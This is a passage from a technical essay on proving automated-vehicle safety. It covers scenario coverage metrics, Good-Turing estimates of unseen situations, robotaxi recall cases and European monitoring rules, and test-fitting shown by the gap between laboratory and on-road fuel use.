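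One reply to Kalra and Paddock is that developers don't start from complete ignorance, because they take many precautions before a vehicle drives anywhere. A co-author of a later study argued this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, and said the useful question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence developers already have. How much it adds depends heavily on that earlier confidence, and strong claims are still hard to prove.

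Bayesian statistics expresses such confidence as a prior, a probability assigned to each possible fatality rate before the test. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives the same requirement of 30 million hours. The widely used Jeffreys prior puts more weight near zero and reduces it to about 19 million, without any new evidence about the vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for turning experience with earlier vehicles into a prior, and even a small software change can make that experience unrepresentative.

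### Have all the scenario types turned up?

Because counting deaths takes so long, some researchers count types of scenario instead. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, proposed a rule for when to stop collecting data. They treat the search as a coupon collector's problem, the puzzle of how many football stickers a child must buy to complete the album. Their method has five steps:

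1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate the share of each.
2. Add one imaginary type that has not turned up yet, give it a probability p_new, and scale down the others so that the total is still 1.
3. Let a computer draw scenarios at random until it has drawn every type at least once, including the imaginary one. Repeat this many times.
4. Find S, the number of draws within which a chosen share of the runs, say 99 per cent, had a complete set.
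5. Compare S with the number of scenarios actually recorded. If the recordings exceed S and the imaginary type has still not appeared, stop.

They tried this on four distributions of scenario types. The table gives S at the 99 per cent level.

| Distribution | Known types | p_new = 1 in 1,000 | p_new = 1 in 10,000 | p_new = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 1,000 recorded scenarios | 15 | 4,608 | 45,930 | 510,755 |
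| Motorway, 50,000 recorded scenarios | 45 | 4,594 | 46,561 | 512,982 |
| City, 1,000 recorded scenarios | 6 | 4,634 | 45,881 | 460,993 |
| City, 50,000 recorded scenarios | 30 | 62,250 | 63,862 | 458,658 |

In the second row, S is 46,561, so 50,000 recorded scenarios are enough to rule out a missing scenario type whose probability is 1 in 10,000. For a type ten times rarer, S is 512,982, so collection has to continue.

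The number of known types hardly affects S, because the rarest type takes longest to find and the others have usually turned up by then. When the imaginary type is much the rarest, S is roughly −ln(0.01)/p_new, which gives 4,605, 46,052 and 460,517 for the three columns. This is the formula behind the rule of three, with scenarios in place of hours. The last row differs from these values in the first two columns because its distribution already contains fifteen very rare types, some with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

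Three of the four distributions are invented, and the other comes from American driving data that researchers had sorted by hand into six types. S depends mostly on p_new, so the choice of distribution matters less. But the analyst has to choose p_new, and Hauer and colleagues admit that it is hard to pick a good value in advance. If a vehicle meets 100 scenarios an hour, a type with a probability of 1 in 100,000 occurs once every 1,000 hours on average. To rule out a type that occurs once in a million hours, the analyst would need 460 million scenarios, or 4.6 million hours of recordings.

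The method also assumes that the recorded scenarios are independent and come from the right places. Scenarios from the same traffic jam are not independent, so 50,000 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in the mountains.

Another limitation is that the 99 per cent refers to a single imaginary type. Suppose there are really 100 such types, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A collection of 50,000 scenarios would very probably contain any particular one of them, but there is about an even chance that it would miss at least one. The stopping rule works badly if rare types are numerous, and the heavy tail of real traffic suggests that they are.

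### A thousand rare types

Suppose there are 1,000 types of scenario, such as a parasol in the road, a loose horse, or a boat that has slipped off its trailer. Each type occurs on average once in a million hours of driving, independently of the others. A developer records 100,000 hours and catalogues every type that appears.

The chance that a given type has not appeared is e^(−0.1), or 90.5 per cent, so about 905 types are still unseen. Each still occurs once in a million hours, so the vehicle will meet one of the 905 roughly every 1,100 hours.

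| Hours recorded | Types still unseen | Types seen exactly once | Average time until an unseen type occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 990 | 10 | 1,010 hours |
| 100,000 | 905 | 90 | 1,100 hours |
| 1 million | 368 | 368 | 2,700 hours |
| 3 million | 50 | 149 | 20,000 hours |

Increasing the recording from 10,000 to 100,000 hours reduces the rate at which a vehicle meets situations missing from the catalogue by less than a tenth. The coverage figure does not show this. If the vehicle meets 100 situations an hour and the catalogue contains all but the missing ones, coverage after 100,000 hours is above 99.999 per cent. Yet a fleet that drives 5.5 million hours a year would meet missing situations about 5,000 times a year, or 14 times a day.

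A real developer doesn't know that there are 1,000 rare types, but can still estimate how often the unseen ones occur. The method comes from Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. It uses the number of types seen exactly once:

rate of unseen types ≈ types seen exactly once / hours driven

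In the example, about 90 types have turned up exactly once in 100,000 hours. Dividing 90 by 100,000 gives 0.0009 per hour, or one every 1,100 hours, which matches the true rate at which unseen types turn up. For a type with rate r, the expected contribution to the unseen rate after t hours is r × e^(−rt). The chance of having seen it exactly once is rt × e^(−rt), and dividing that by t gives the same expression. This is true of every type, so the developer doesn't need to know how many types there are or how often each occurs.

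The estimate is subject to chance. With about 90 such types, the developer could say only that a new one will appear, on average, every 900 to 1,400 hours. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) showed that for n independent observations, the mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is at most about 0.62/n, whatever the true distribution.

The estimate has more serious limits than random error. It gives the frequency of unseen types but not what they are or how dangerous they are. It applies only to driving like that in the recordings, so a developer who records in Rotterdam learns little about Lyon. It also depends on what counts as a type. If analysts store the parasol, the horse and the boat all as "obstacle in lane", these events no longer count as types seen only once, and the estimate falls towards zero even though the vehicle is no safer.

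*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) examined this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. It extended the Good-Turing idea to situations with fewer than some minimum number of examples, since a single example is rarely enough to train or test a system. Describing each recording only by the person's activity gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number to 44, and adding the intensity of the movement raised it to 78, with a growing share of the data in states that had few examples. With a still finer description, about 95 per cent of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples.

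That percentage reflects the chosen level of detail at least as much as the data. Pal and colleagues also calculated it from the observed frequencies, which give unseen states a probability of zero, so it isn't a Good-Turing estimate of what was missing altogether. Their general point still applies to driving. Merging types can only make a collection look more complete, so an estimate of what is missing based on broad types is a lower limit.

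### Enough cases of each type

Even if the catalogue includes cut-ins, a tester still has to decide how many to run. By the rule of three, if a vehicle passes 300 cut-ins drawn at random in proportion to their frequency in traffic, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail fewer than 1 per cent of cut-ins in traffic. The earlier sampling example showed that this is far from enough.

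If the whole target of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour were allotted to cut-ins and every failure killed someone, a vehicle that met two cut-ins an hour could fail in at most one of every 20 million. Showing this would require 60 million simulated cut-ins without a failure. At a minute each on 100 computers, the runs would take about 14 months. That is feasible, unlike the equivalent road test, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator and the recorded distribution of cut-ins.

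Testers who divide each parameter into steps have to assume that the vehicle behaves similarly between the tested values. Betschinske and colleagues cite research showing that this assumption does not hold in general, and a survey that found no method to guarantee that it holds.

### What coverage measures count

In their 2025 review of scenario metrics, de Gelder and colleagues sort coverage measures by whether they produce a percentage and whether they can reach 100 per cent. A percentage needs a known total. For example, an analyst can count the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in a dataset but cannot calculate what share of all possible sequences they represent. The measures that can reach 100 per cent start from a predefined list or set of rules. The table shows several of the review's measures.

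| What the analyst counts | What the result can miss |
|---|---|
| Labels, such as "lorry", that occur in each scenario category | Combinations of labels, and anything without a label |
| Recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario | Important detail, if the categories are broad |
| Nearby road users who take part in a scenario | Road users outside the chosen distance |
| The part of the parameter space near a recorded case | Parameters that nobody chose |
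| The part of each parameter's range that tests reach | Combinations of values |
| Units in the vehicle's neural network that tests activate | Whether the vehicle did the right thing |

Tests can cover every value of every parameter and still miss most combinations. For the cut-in with four parameters and ten values for each, ten tests are enough to use every value once, but they cover only 0.1 per cent of the 10,000 combinations.

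de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, tried the first three measures on drone recordings of German motorway traffic. Software found over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, and the researchers checked them for 18 labels. Every category had at least ten scenarios with every label, so label coverage was 100 per cent if ten examples are enough. If the requirement is 100, some pairs fall short. For example, only 17 merges into an occupied lane had a car alongside on the left, and this pair would contribute 17 per cent to the average.

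Coverage was lower when measured by time. About 75 per cent of the recorded moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, either there was no other vehicle nearby or none matched any of the ten descriptions. The researchers note that adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the one under study), would raise the figure to 100 per cent. The recorded traffic would be unchanged. A category as broad as "driving on motorway" would have the same effect, and so can software that detects scenarios where there are none.

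Other recent tools also depend on a prior list. *SCOUT*, by Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) of Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, automates the labelling. A large vision-language model, an AI system that processes images and text, learns from human examples to identify which of a fixed set of conflicts a driving scene contains. A smaller model then learns to reproduce those labels from data that the vehicle's perception software already computes. This makes it practical to check huge amounts of driving, but the list of 95 conflict types came from a study of human drivers, so a conflict that only software would get into may have no label.

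*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes a way to list combinations of features that could occur but don't appear in the recordings. If the features include rain, night and a cyclist, and no recording has all three, the analyst knows to look for that combination next. This list is more useful to an engineer than a percentage alone, though it is also limited to the specified features.

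The "ODD Coverage Score" in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) is cruder. It rates scenario-generation tools on six dimensions, such as road types and the presence of pedestrians and cyclists, and weights them equally in an average. Each mark runs from 0.1 to 1, so a tool that gets 0.1 for pedestrians and cyclists and 1 for everything else scores 85 out of 100. The six dimensions do not include weather or light.

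Nobody has established how high these figures should be. Betschinske and colleagues searched the literature for coverage thresholds and found none. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp leave suitable values to future research, and note that a low score may be harmless because some combinations rarely occur. An assessor can therefore learn little from a manufacturer's report of 95 per cent coverage without knowing what the percentage measures and what is in the other 5 per cent.

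### Putting a number on the residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has taken all its safety measures. ISO 21448 requires evidence that this risk is acceptable for both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. In work funded by the car-parts supplier Continental, Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to produce such evidence with less road driving.

On paper, the most effective way to shorten the test is to count an event more common than harm. Suppose that a vehicle sometimes brakes for no reason. This kills someone only if another car is close behind, its driver can't avoid the crash, and the crash is fatal. If the probabilities of these are 1 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, then one unnecessary braking in 10,000 is fatal. A target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour therefore allows one such braking per 1,000 hours, and by the rule of three the tester needs 3,000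 hours without one instead of 30 million without a death. But if one unnecessary braking in 1,000 is actually fatal, the test is ten times too short. The calculation also covers only this fault. Every other fault needs its own calculation, which is impossible for faults that nobody has identified.

Redundant sensors could similarly reduce the test driving needed. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss one obstacle in a million. But heavy rain can affect both at once, so their errors may not be independent. Another method, extreme value theory, extrapolates from near misses to collisions. In published trials, its results were consistent with accident statistics after much less driving, but they varied a good deal with how the researchers measured closeness.

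TNO's StreetWise method produces a risk figure too, but scenario types that are missing from the database contribute nothing to it, so the total is too low by an unknown amount. An assessor could add a term for them:

risk from unseen types = rate of unseen types × probability of death per encounter

For the 1,000 rare types after 100,000 hours, the Good-Turing estimate gives the first factor as 0.0009 per hour. If one encounter in 9,000 were fatal, the unseen types alone would account for the whole target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Nobody has tested the vehicle in these situations, so whether the real proportion is higher or lower is a matter of judgement. The calculation still shows how much an approval depends on the vehicle's general ability to cope with situations it has not been tested in.

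Betschinske and colleagues found that every approach had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road driving. They describe their ratings as subjective. Their conclusion is more credible because their sponsor would presumably have welcomed a valid shortcut.

### What the descriptors leave out

All these calculations start by describing traffic in terms of chosen features, or descriptors, such as gap, speed and type of vehicle. Suppose that a database records the distance, speed and lane of every lorry ahead, but not its colour. A developer tests every combination in simulation, always with a grey lorry, and the vehicle passes every time. Coverage is 100 per cent because colour is not a descriptor, but on the road the camera cannot distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the vehicle drives into it.

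More data of the same kind would not have revealed the gap. White trailers may appear thousands of times in the recordings, but the database labels them all "slower lorry ahead". Because that type is common, the Good-Turing estimate doesn't reflect anything unusual, and the developer would stop collecting data under the coupon collector's rule. A coverage figure is a fraction whose numerator and denominator both consist of combinations of the chosen descriptors, so a feature outside the description changes neither. Neurohr and colleagues make the same point about automated searches for dangerous cases, which can find only dangers that the chosen parameters influence.

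De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage, which is the breadth of a set of scenarios, from completeness, which is whether each description contains everything relevant. In their example, a description has to include the colour of the car in front if the system responds to it, but a system that doesn't use cameras may not need that information. The same database can therefore be complete for one vehicle and incomplete for another, so a single certification of completeness can't cover every vehicle.

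There is still no accepted way to measure how complete a catalogue is. One research group has set out how to argue that a set of scenario categories is complete, but the group requires the set to capture all relevant situations "adequately" without specifying what "adequately" means. Betschinske and colleagues think it is probably impossible to write a description that covers every influence in the real world.

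Adding descriptors is the obvious remedy, but each one multiplies the number of combinations. Most of the new combinations will have few or no recorded examples, so the coverage figure drops as the description improves. A manufacturer whose approval depends on a high coverage figure therefore has a reason to use few descriptors.

Researchers have also looked for evidence that does not depend on a description of traffic. One approach is to measure the software's internal activity, such as the share of a neural network's units that the tests activate. This can reveal parts of the network that the tests never exercised, but a unit can be active while the vehicle makes a mistake. Another approach is to replay raw recordings, which preserves everything the sensors captured, including details such as the colour of a lorry, at least as long as the vehicle behaves as the original driver did.

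Repeated tests can also partly check whether a scenario's description leaves out something that matters. If a vehicle brakes in time in 95 of 100 road encounters that the database treats as identical, and late in the other five, something missing from the description probably made the difference. An engineer who compares the five with the rest may notice that the trailers in those five were all white. This works only if the missing feature varies between encounters, as trailer colour does on real roads but not in a simulator that draws every lorry in grey.

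Even a complete description of the ODD might not cover all of real driving. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp point out that their measures compare scenarios with the conditions engineers designed the system for, not the conditions the vehicle actually meets. They leave open how well the two match, and the developer can find out only by observing what happens on the road.

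## Unlisted situations after approval: incidents and monitoring

Most of the public evidence on how automated vehicles behave in service comes from the United States, where a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a public recall report. The robotaxis in these reports never went through European type approval, so their failures don't prove that a European catalogue had a gap. But the reports usually explain what the software got wrong, so readers can make an informed guess about whether the developer's tests lacked a whole type of scenario, part of a parameter's range, or a particular combination of familiar elements.

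### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side, is extended. Waymo designed its cars to do this, but in autumn 2025 some of them stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the arm was still out.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to a conflict between two features. One made the car wait for the bus, and the other kept it from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. Both had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. Then a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it moved off to clear the way.

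A combination inside the software was new, though the type of scenario and the traffic were not, and a catalogue of traffic situations cannot list such combinations. Rerunning a catalogue's school-bus scenario after the update could still have caught the fault, if the test had required the car to stay stopped until the arm went in. The faulty software would have passed a test that ended once the car had stopped.

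### Roadworks, a flood and a pedestrian

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a slip road and into planned motorway roadworks, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo attributed the May events to a failure to recognise the roadworks, software that gave more weight to avoiding some other hazard on the motorway, or both.

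Roadworks are foreseeable. The definitions in UN Regulation 157 list them among events that a lane-keeping system is very likely to meet without warning. The Phoenix cars apparently failed on particular ways of signing a closure, which is closest to a missing range. In the Bay Area, at least some of the problems seem to have come from cones combined with a second hazard.

A flooded road gives a clearer example of a missing range. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026) describes how an empty Waymo came to deep water on 20 April 2026, on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. According to NHTSA's letter on the recall (2026), the defect was that on higher-speed roads the software might slow the car and then let it drive into standing water. Slowing suggests that the car had detected something. Its response was inadequate only above a certain road speed.

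The best-known case dates from October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her too, and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is a sensible response to many crashes, and any developer would test for a pedestrian in the road. The danger came from the combination, because the car started to pull over with a person underneath it.

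| Incident | What the tests apparently lacked | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | Combination: waiting for a bus, and a rule against blocking it | Waiting now takes priority |
| Motorway roadworks, 2026 | Range of closure signs (Phoenix); combination of cones and another hazard (Bay Area) | Motorway driving suspended, then new software |
| Flooded road, 2026 | Range: roads with higher speeds | Tighter weather limits and new maps, as an interim measure |
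| Cruise, 2023 | Combination: a pull-over with a pedestrian under the car | The car stays put after such a crash |

None of these incidents was of an unlisted type. The closest was in November 2026, when a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on a Californian motorway. Even that situation was partly covered, because draft UN guidance from April, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives "not overtake" as an example of an instruction that an automated vehicle may receive from police and other road-safety agents.

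Recalls are a biased sample, however, because companies file them for patterns they can identify and repair. A strange event that happens once may never lead to a recall. Still, these cases suggest that adding more types of scenario to the catalogue would not have helped much, though more varied tests of the known types might have. Tests that continue after the car stops might have been particularly useful, because both the school-bus failure and the Cruise dragging began after the car had correctly stopped.

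### What manufacturers must report in Europe

The European Commission's regulation for fully automated vehicles defines monitoring and reporting separately. In-service monitoring uses the manufacturer's data and data from other sources, which could include police records or complaints. In-service reporting covers only what the manufacturer passes on. Annex III sets three deadlines for it:

| What the manufacturer reports | To whom | How soon |
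|---|---|---|
| A collision while the system is driving, if someone needs medical attention, an airbag deploys or the damage exceeds a threshold | Approval authorities, market surveillance authorities (which check products already on sale) and the Commission | Without delay |
| A listed safety-relevant occurrence that the manufacturer needs to remedy | The same bodies | Within one month |
| Listed occurrences over the year, with evidence that the system performs as well in traffic as it did in the assessment | The authority that granted the approval | Every year |

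The first deadline applies only if there is a collision. Waymo's school-bus failures caused none, so these rules would not have required immediate notification. The manufacturer would have had to include the failures in a one-month report if it judged that they needed a remedy, and otherwise in the annual report.

Reporting in the United States is also fastest for crashes. After a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

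UN Regulation 157 requires the manufacturer of a lane-keeping system to report critical incidents to the approval authority. It also requires a data recorder in the car, whose purpose the United Nations defines as establishing the interactions between the system and the driver. The recorded data help show whether the system or the driver was in control, but they don't include enough about the surrounding traffic to rebuild the event as a scenario.

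The new UN Regulation 185 gives monitoring a larger role, but many details are unsettled. The draft guidance contains reporting templates and thresholds for a critical occurrence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group has listed in-service monitoring among the provisions to improve and its practical implementation as future work.

Two proposals from spring 2026 show why these details matter. SAE suggested that a performance issue should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that. This is reasonable in principle, since every system has small faults, but the manufacturer has the frequency data and will usually make the first analysis. Associations of vehicle makers and suppliers argued that sudden braking is too sensitive a trigger for heavy-vehicle recorders that must keep data for months. They considered a detected collision, together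 with one further trigger, the workable basis for saving data. A recorder that saves data only after a collision would keep none from a lorry that drives through roadworks without hitting anyone.

### From an incident to a software update

The school-bus recall is one of the few cases in which a company has published the dates. They show each stage of the process:

1. **Detection.** On 22 September 2025, Waymo's field monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. Nobody had issued a citation for it.
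2. **Diagnosis.** In October, engineers looked into a rising rate of such events and found the cause.
3. **Decision.** On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release.
4. **Release.** After validation, the fix reached the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November.
5. **Report.** On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall, and on 10 December the company filed it, for 3,067 vehicles.

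The fix reached the first car 44 days after the first known event and the last car after 56 days. NHTSA (2025) estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour, the last on 14 November, while the fix was still going out.

Restricting where the cars drive is much quicker, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the cause. Every affected car had the tighter weather limits by the end of the day the Waymo encountered the flood. This works for floods and motorways, which the operator can identify and avoid. School buses are harder to avoid, although the operator can avoid driving during the hours when they run. The Austin school district asked Waymo to do this at pick-up and drop-off times, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had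 complied.

In Europe, the fourth stage may also involve the authority. Both the EU regulation and UN Regulation 157 provide for an identification number for the software that matters to the approval. If a fix changes the approved characteristics, the manufacturer needs an extension of the approval. This gives the authority a chance to test the fix, which NHTSA did not have before Waymo released its fix. The process takes time, and the old software may still be on the road until it is finished.

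### From an incident to a new scenario

A repair after an incident removes one cause. To protect against other causes, someone has to decide which details of the incident matter, turn it into a scenario, and keep that scenario in the tests.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the American accident investigation board, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after the school-bus fix. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped, and nobody was hurt.

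An engineer could write this up at the three usual levels. The ranges in the middle row are illustrative.

| Level | The Austin incident as a scenario |
|---|---|
| Functional | The vehicle stops for a school bus with its signals on, asks a remote assistant about it, and gets a wrong answer |
| Logical | Bus in any lane, in either direction; 0–6 other vehicles pass it; answer after 2–60 seconds; answer right, wrong or missing |
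| Concrete | Bus in the right-hand lane of the opposite carriageway; four other vehicles pass before the answer; answer "No" after 20 seconds; dry road, daylight |

The vehicle passes the test if it stays stopped until the bus retracts its arms. A less careful engineer might have left out the remote assistant and written only "vehicle meets a school bus with its stop arm out". The software would pass that test every time without the weakness being fixed.

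The EU regulation lists a lost connection and a missing reply as remote-operator failures, but not a wrong answer. Its definition of critical scenarios does mention human factors and miscommunication, so an authority could ask for a test of wrong answers. The first version of the new UN rules did not address remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A scenario that a company draws from its own incident can lead to overfitting, just as a published catalogue can. Engineers know exactly what happened, so they naturally judge a repair by whether it prevents that event. To find out whether the repair works more generally, they would need to test it on held-out variations of the incident. Other manufacturers need the scenario too, because if it stays in one company's test suite, another company may discover the same problem only through an incident of its own. Companies can share scenarios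 through databases such as Safety Pool, but they decide what to contribute.

### Whether the fixes hold

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's school-bus remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo declared the update complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car set off again while a pupil was crossing.

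*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reported Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March. If so, the later changes may have succeeded where the first did not. But a citation requires somebody to notice and pursue the violation, and schools were closed for part of that period. The January incident also had a different cause from the one in the recall, so the first repair may have worked as intended without making the cars reliable around school buses.

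The roadworks case looks worse. Waymo's June update was meant to help its cars recognise roadworks better, prioritise them over other hazards and slow down when they might be among them. The company began returning to motorways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars entered closed lanes 11 more times, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None of the entries caused a collision or an injury.

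| | Before the June update | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 April – 18 May | 1 October – 9 November |
| Known entries into closed roads or lanes | At least 13 | 11 |
| Days | 38 | 40 |

The counts are similar, but the update may still have helped, because Waymo had restricted motorway driving for part of the first period and its fleet has probably driven more motorway miles since. Nobody outside the company can calculate a rate without the mileage figures. The Californian authorities did not wait for a rate before barring the cars from the state's motorways from 11 November. They acted because of "recurring incursions" into roadworks despite the earlier corrections, as *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported. Waymo then suspended motorway trips in its other markets. It has recalled 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November it had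 no final remedy.

These are two problems at one company, and successful repairs attract little attention. But the two cases show that a regulator shouldn't treat an incident as closed just because every car has received the update. Evidence that a repair works has to come from later driving, and it has to include how often the cars met the relevant situation as well as how often they failed.

### The limits of learning from incidents

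The most serious objection to relying on monitoring is that the first occurrence puts other people at risk. The pupil crossing the road in Austin had not agreed to take part in a test. The first occurrence is also rarely the only one, because every car in a fleet runs much the same program, so seven cars could make the same kind of mistake in the Bay Area in a single day. In Phoenix, five cars repeated on 19 April what one had done on 11 April, and Waymo's safety committee began meeting the day after.

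Manufacturers also control most of the data. Waymo's monitoring had recorded the school-bus behaviour by 22 September, but NHTSA opened its investigation in October after a media report, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency could only infer from the fleet's mileage that earlier incidents were likely. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA and later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. Much of what outsiders know about the Waymo cases comes from cameras that the company doesn't own, such as those on Austin's school buses and the phone of a driver who filmed the police incident. A European authority that relies on manufacturers' reports would benefit from collecting such evidence itself, since the EU's definition of monitoring already allows for other sources.

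Supporters of monitoring reply that nothing else can reveal an event nobody could have listed, because no audit or simulation would include it. They add that banning automated vehicles would leave the roads to human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. The reply is correct as far as it goes. Waymo's monitoring found the first school-bus event before anyone complained, and one repair can reach thousands of cars in under two weeks, whereas human drivers have to learn one at a time. But someone had listed school buses, roadworks and floods. For such hazards, monitoring is a second line of defence, and a company can't excuse thin testing by pointing to other events that were unforeseeable.

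The reply is even weaker for small fleets. Twelve citations in about 14 million miles is one for every 1.2 million. A European operator with 20 shuttles, each covering 150 miles a day, drives 1.1 million miles a year. If its shuttles had a fault that occurred equally often, it would see about one such event a year, too few to show a rising rate that would alert its engineers. Pooling reports across operators would help, provided they run the same software and describe events the same way.

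The EU's limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year therefore restricts how much harm a hidden fault can do, but it also slows the collection of evidence that would expose the fault. Automated valet parking is now exempt from the limit, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reported. Lifting the limit there first is sensible, because vehicles in car parks can encounter many unusual situations at speeds where the first such encounter is less likely to be fatal.

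## Evidence that vehicles and driving software are fitted to known tests

Carmakers worked with published tests for decades before anyone sold an automated vehicle, so there is a long record of what they do when they know a test in advance. Researchers have compared official results for exhaust emissions and crash protection with results in conditions that the official tests leave out. More recently, others have done the same for driving software in a simulator. Results were usually worse outside the known test. The reasons range from criminal fraud to engineers sensibly starting with what the tests measured.

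### Fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road

As part of type approval in Europe, a laboratory measures a car's carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, which are proportional to its fuel consumption. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Before 2017 this pattern was the New European Driving Cycle, which regulators had last changed in the 1990s. In 2009 the European Union set mandatory targets for manufacturers' average laboratory CO2 emissions, with penalties for missing them.

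The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compares these values with fuel use on the road. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, pooled records of about 1.3 million cars from eight countries. Their 15 sources included fuel cards, company fleets, magazine tests and Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers log their mileage and fuel. They expressed the difference as

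gap = (road value − laboratory value) / laboratory value

and found that it grew from about 8 per cent for cars of 2001 to 39 per cent for cars of 2017. Combining the gap with the average laboratory value gives a rough idea of how much cars really improved:

| | 2001 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average laboratory value | 170 g/km | 119 g/km | −30% |
| Gap | 8% | 39% | |
| Implied value on the road | 184 g/km | 165 g/km | −10% |

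Laboratory values fell by 51 g/km, but values on the road fell by only about 18 g/km. This closely matches the definition of overfitting to the catalogue.

The gap grew in every sample, whereas an unusual sample of drivers would produce a constant gap. Drivers could still explain part of it, for instance if people who log their fuel drive faster than others. The council's 2014 analysis of individual models also found that the gap increased sharply when a manufacturer redesigned a model. A redesign usually means a new approval test, and buyers have no reason to change their driving that year.

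Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues (2015), in *From Laboratory to Road*, an earlier edition, estimated where the gap came from. For cars of 2014, when it stood at 40 per cent, they arrived at four causes:

| Cause | Share of the gap | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| How the laboratory runs the roller test | More than half | A favourable battery charge; special driving techniques; parts that differ from those in production cars |
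| How engineers measure road load | About a quarter | Choice and preparation of tyres; choice of test track |
| Technology that saves more in the test than on the road | About a tenth | Stop-start systems; hybrid drives |
| Equipment that the test ignores or only partly counts | About a tenth | Air conditioning |

Road load is the air and rolling resistance that the laboratory's rollers must reproduce during the official test. Engineers measure it by letting a car coast to a slower speed on an outdoor track. If they fit tyres that roll unusually easily, the car coasts further, the laboratory sets the rollers to resist less, and the car burns less fuel throughout the official test, whatever tyres customers' cars have.

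The first two causes are forms of tuning to the test. The rules left room for these choices, and *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) describes manufacturers as apparently "taking advantage of permitted flexibilities", though it says this is not meant to incriminate them. Stop-start systems are closer to honest engineering because they do save fuel, but they save more in a test with long periods at a standstill than on an open road.

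### What a better laboratory test changed

From September 2017, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure gradually replaced the old test. It uses a more dynamic speed pattern and leaves less freedom in the preparation. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, measured the effect with Spritmonitor data. For cars registered in 2018, the gap between real-world and official values was 30 per cent under the old test and about 8 per cent under the new one. The gap under the new test rose to 12 per cent for cars registered in 2023.

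Better data now come from meters that record fuel use and distance. The European Environment Agency explains that new cars have had to carry them since 2021. Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from nearly 8 million cars. The gap, excluding plug-in hybrids, was 18 per cent for cars of 2021 and 19 per cent for cars of 2023. These figures are higher than Spritmonitor's, probably because the data include many company cars, which tend to have larger gaps than private ones.

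In 2023, plug-in hybrids' emissions on the road were about five times the official value, and the gap had grown by half in two years. This is mainly because the official calculation assumes that owners drive on electricity far more than they do. It's hard to call this tuning, since the manufacturer doesn't have to do anything special in the laboratory and benefits from the wrong assumption just by selling more plug-in hybrids.

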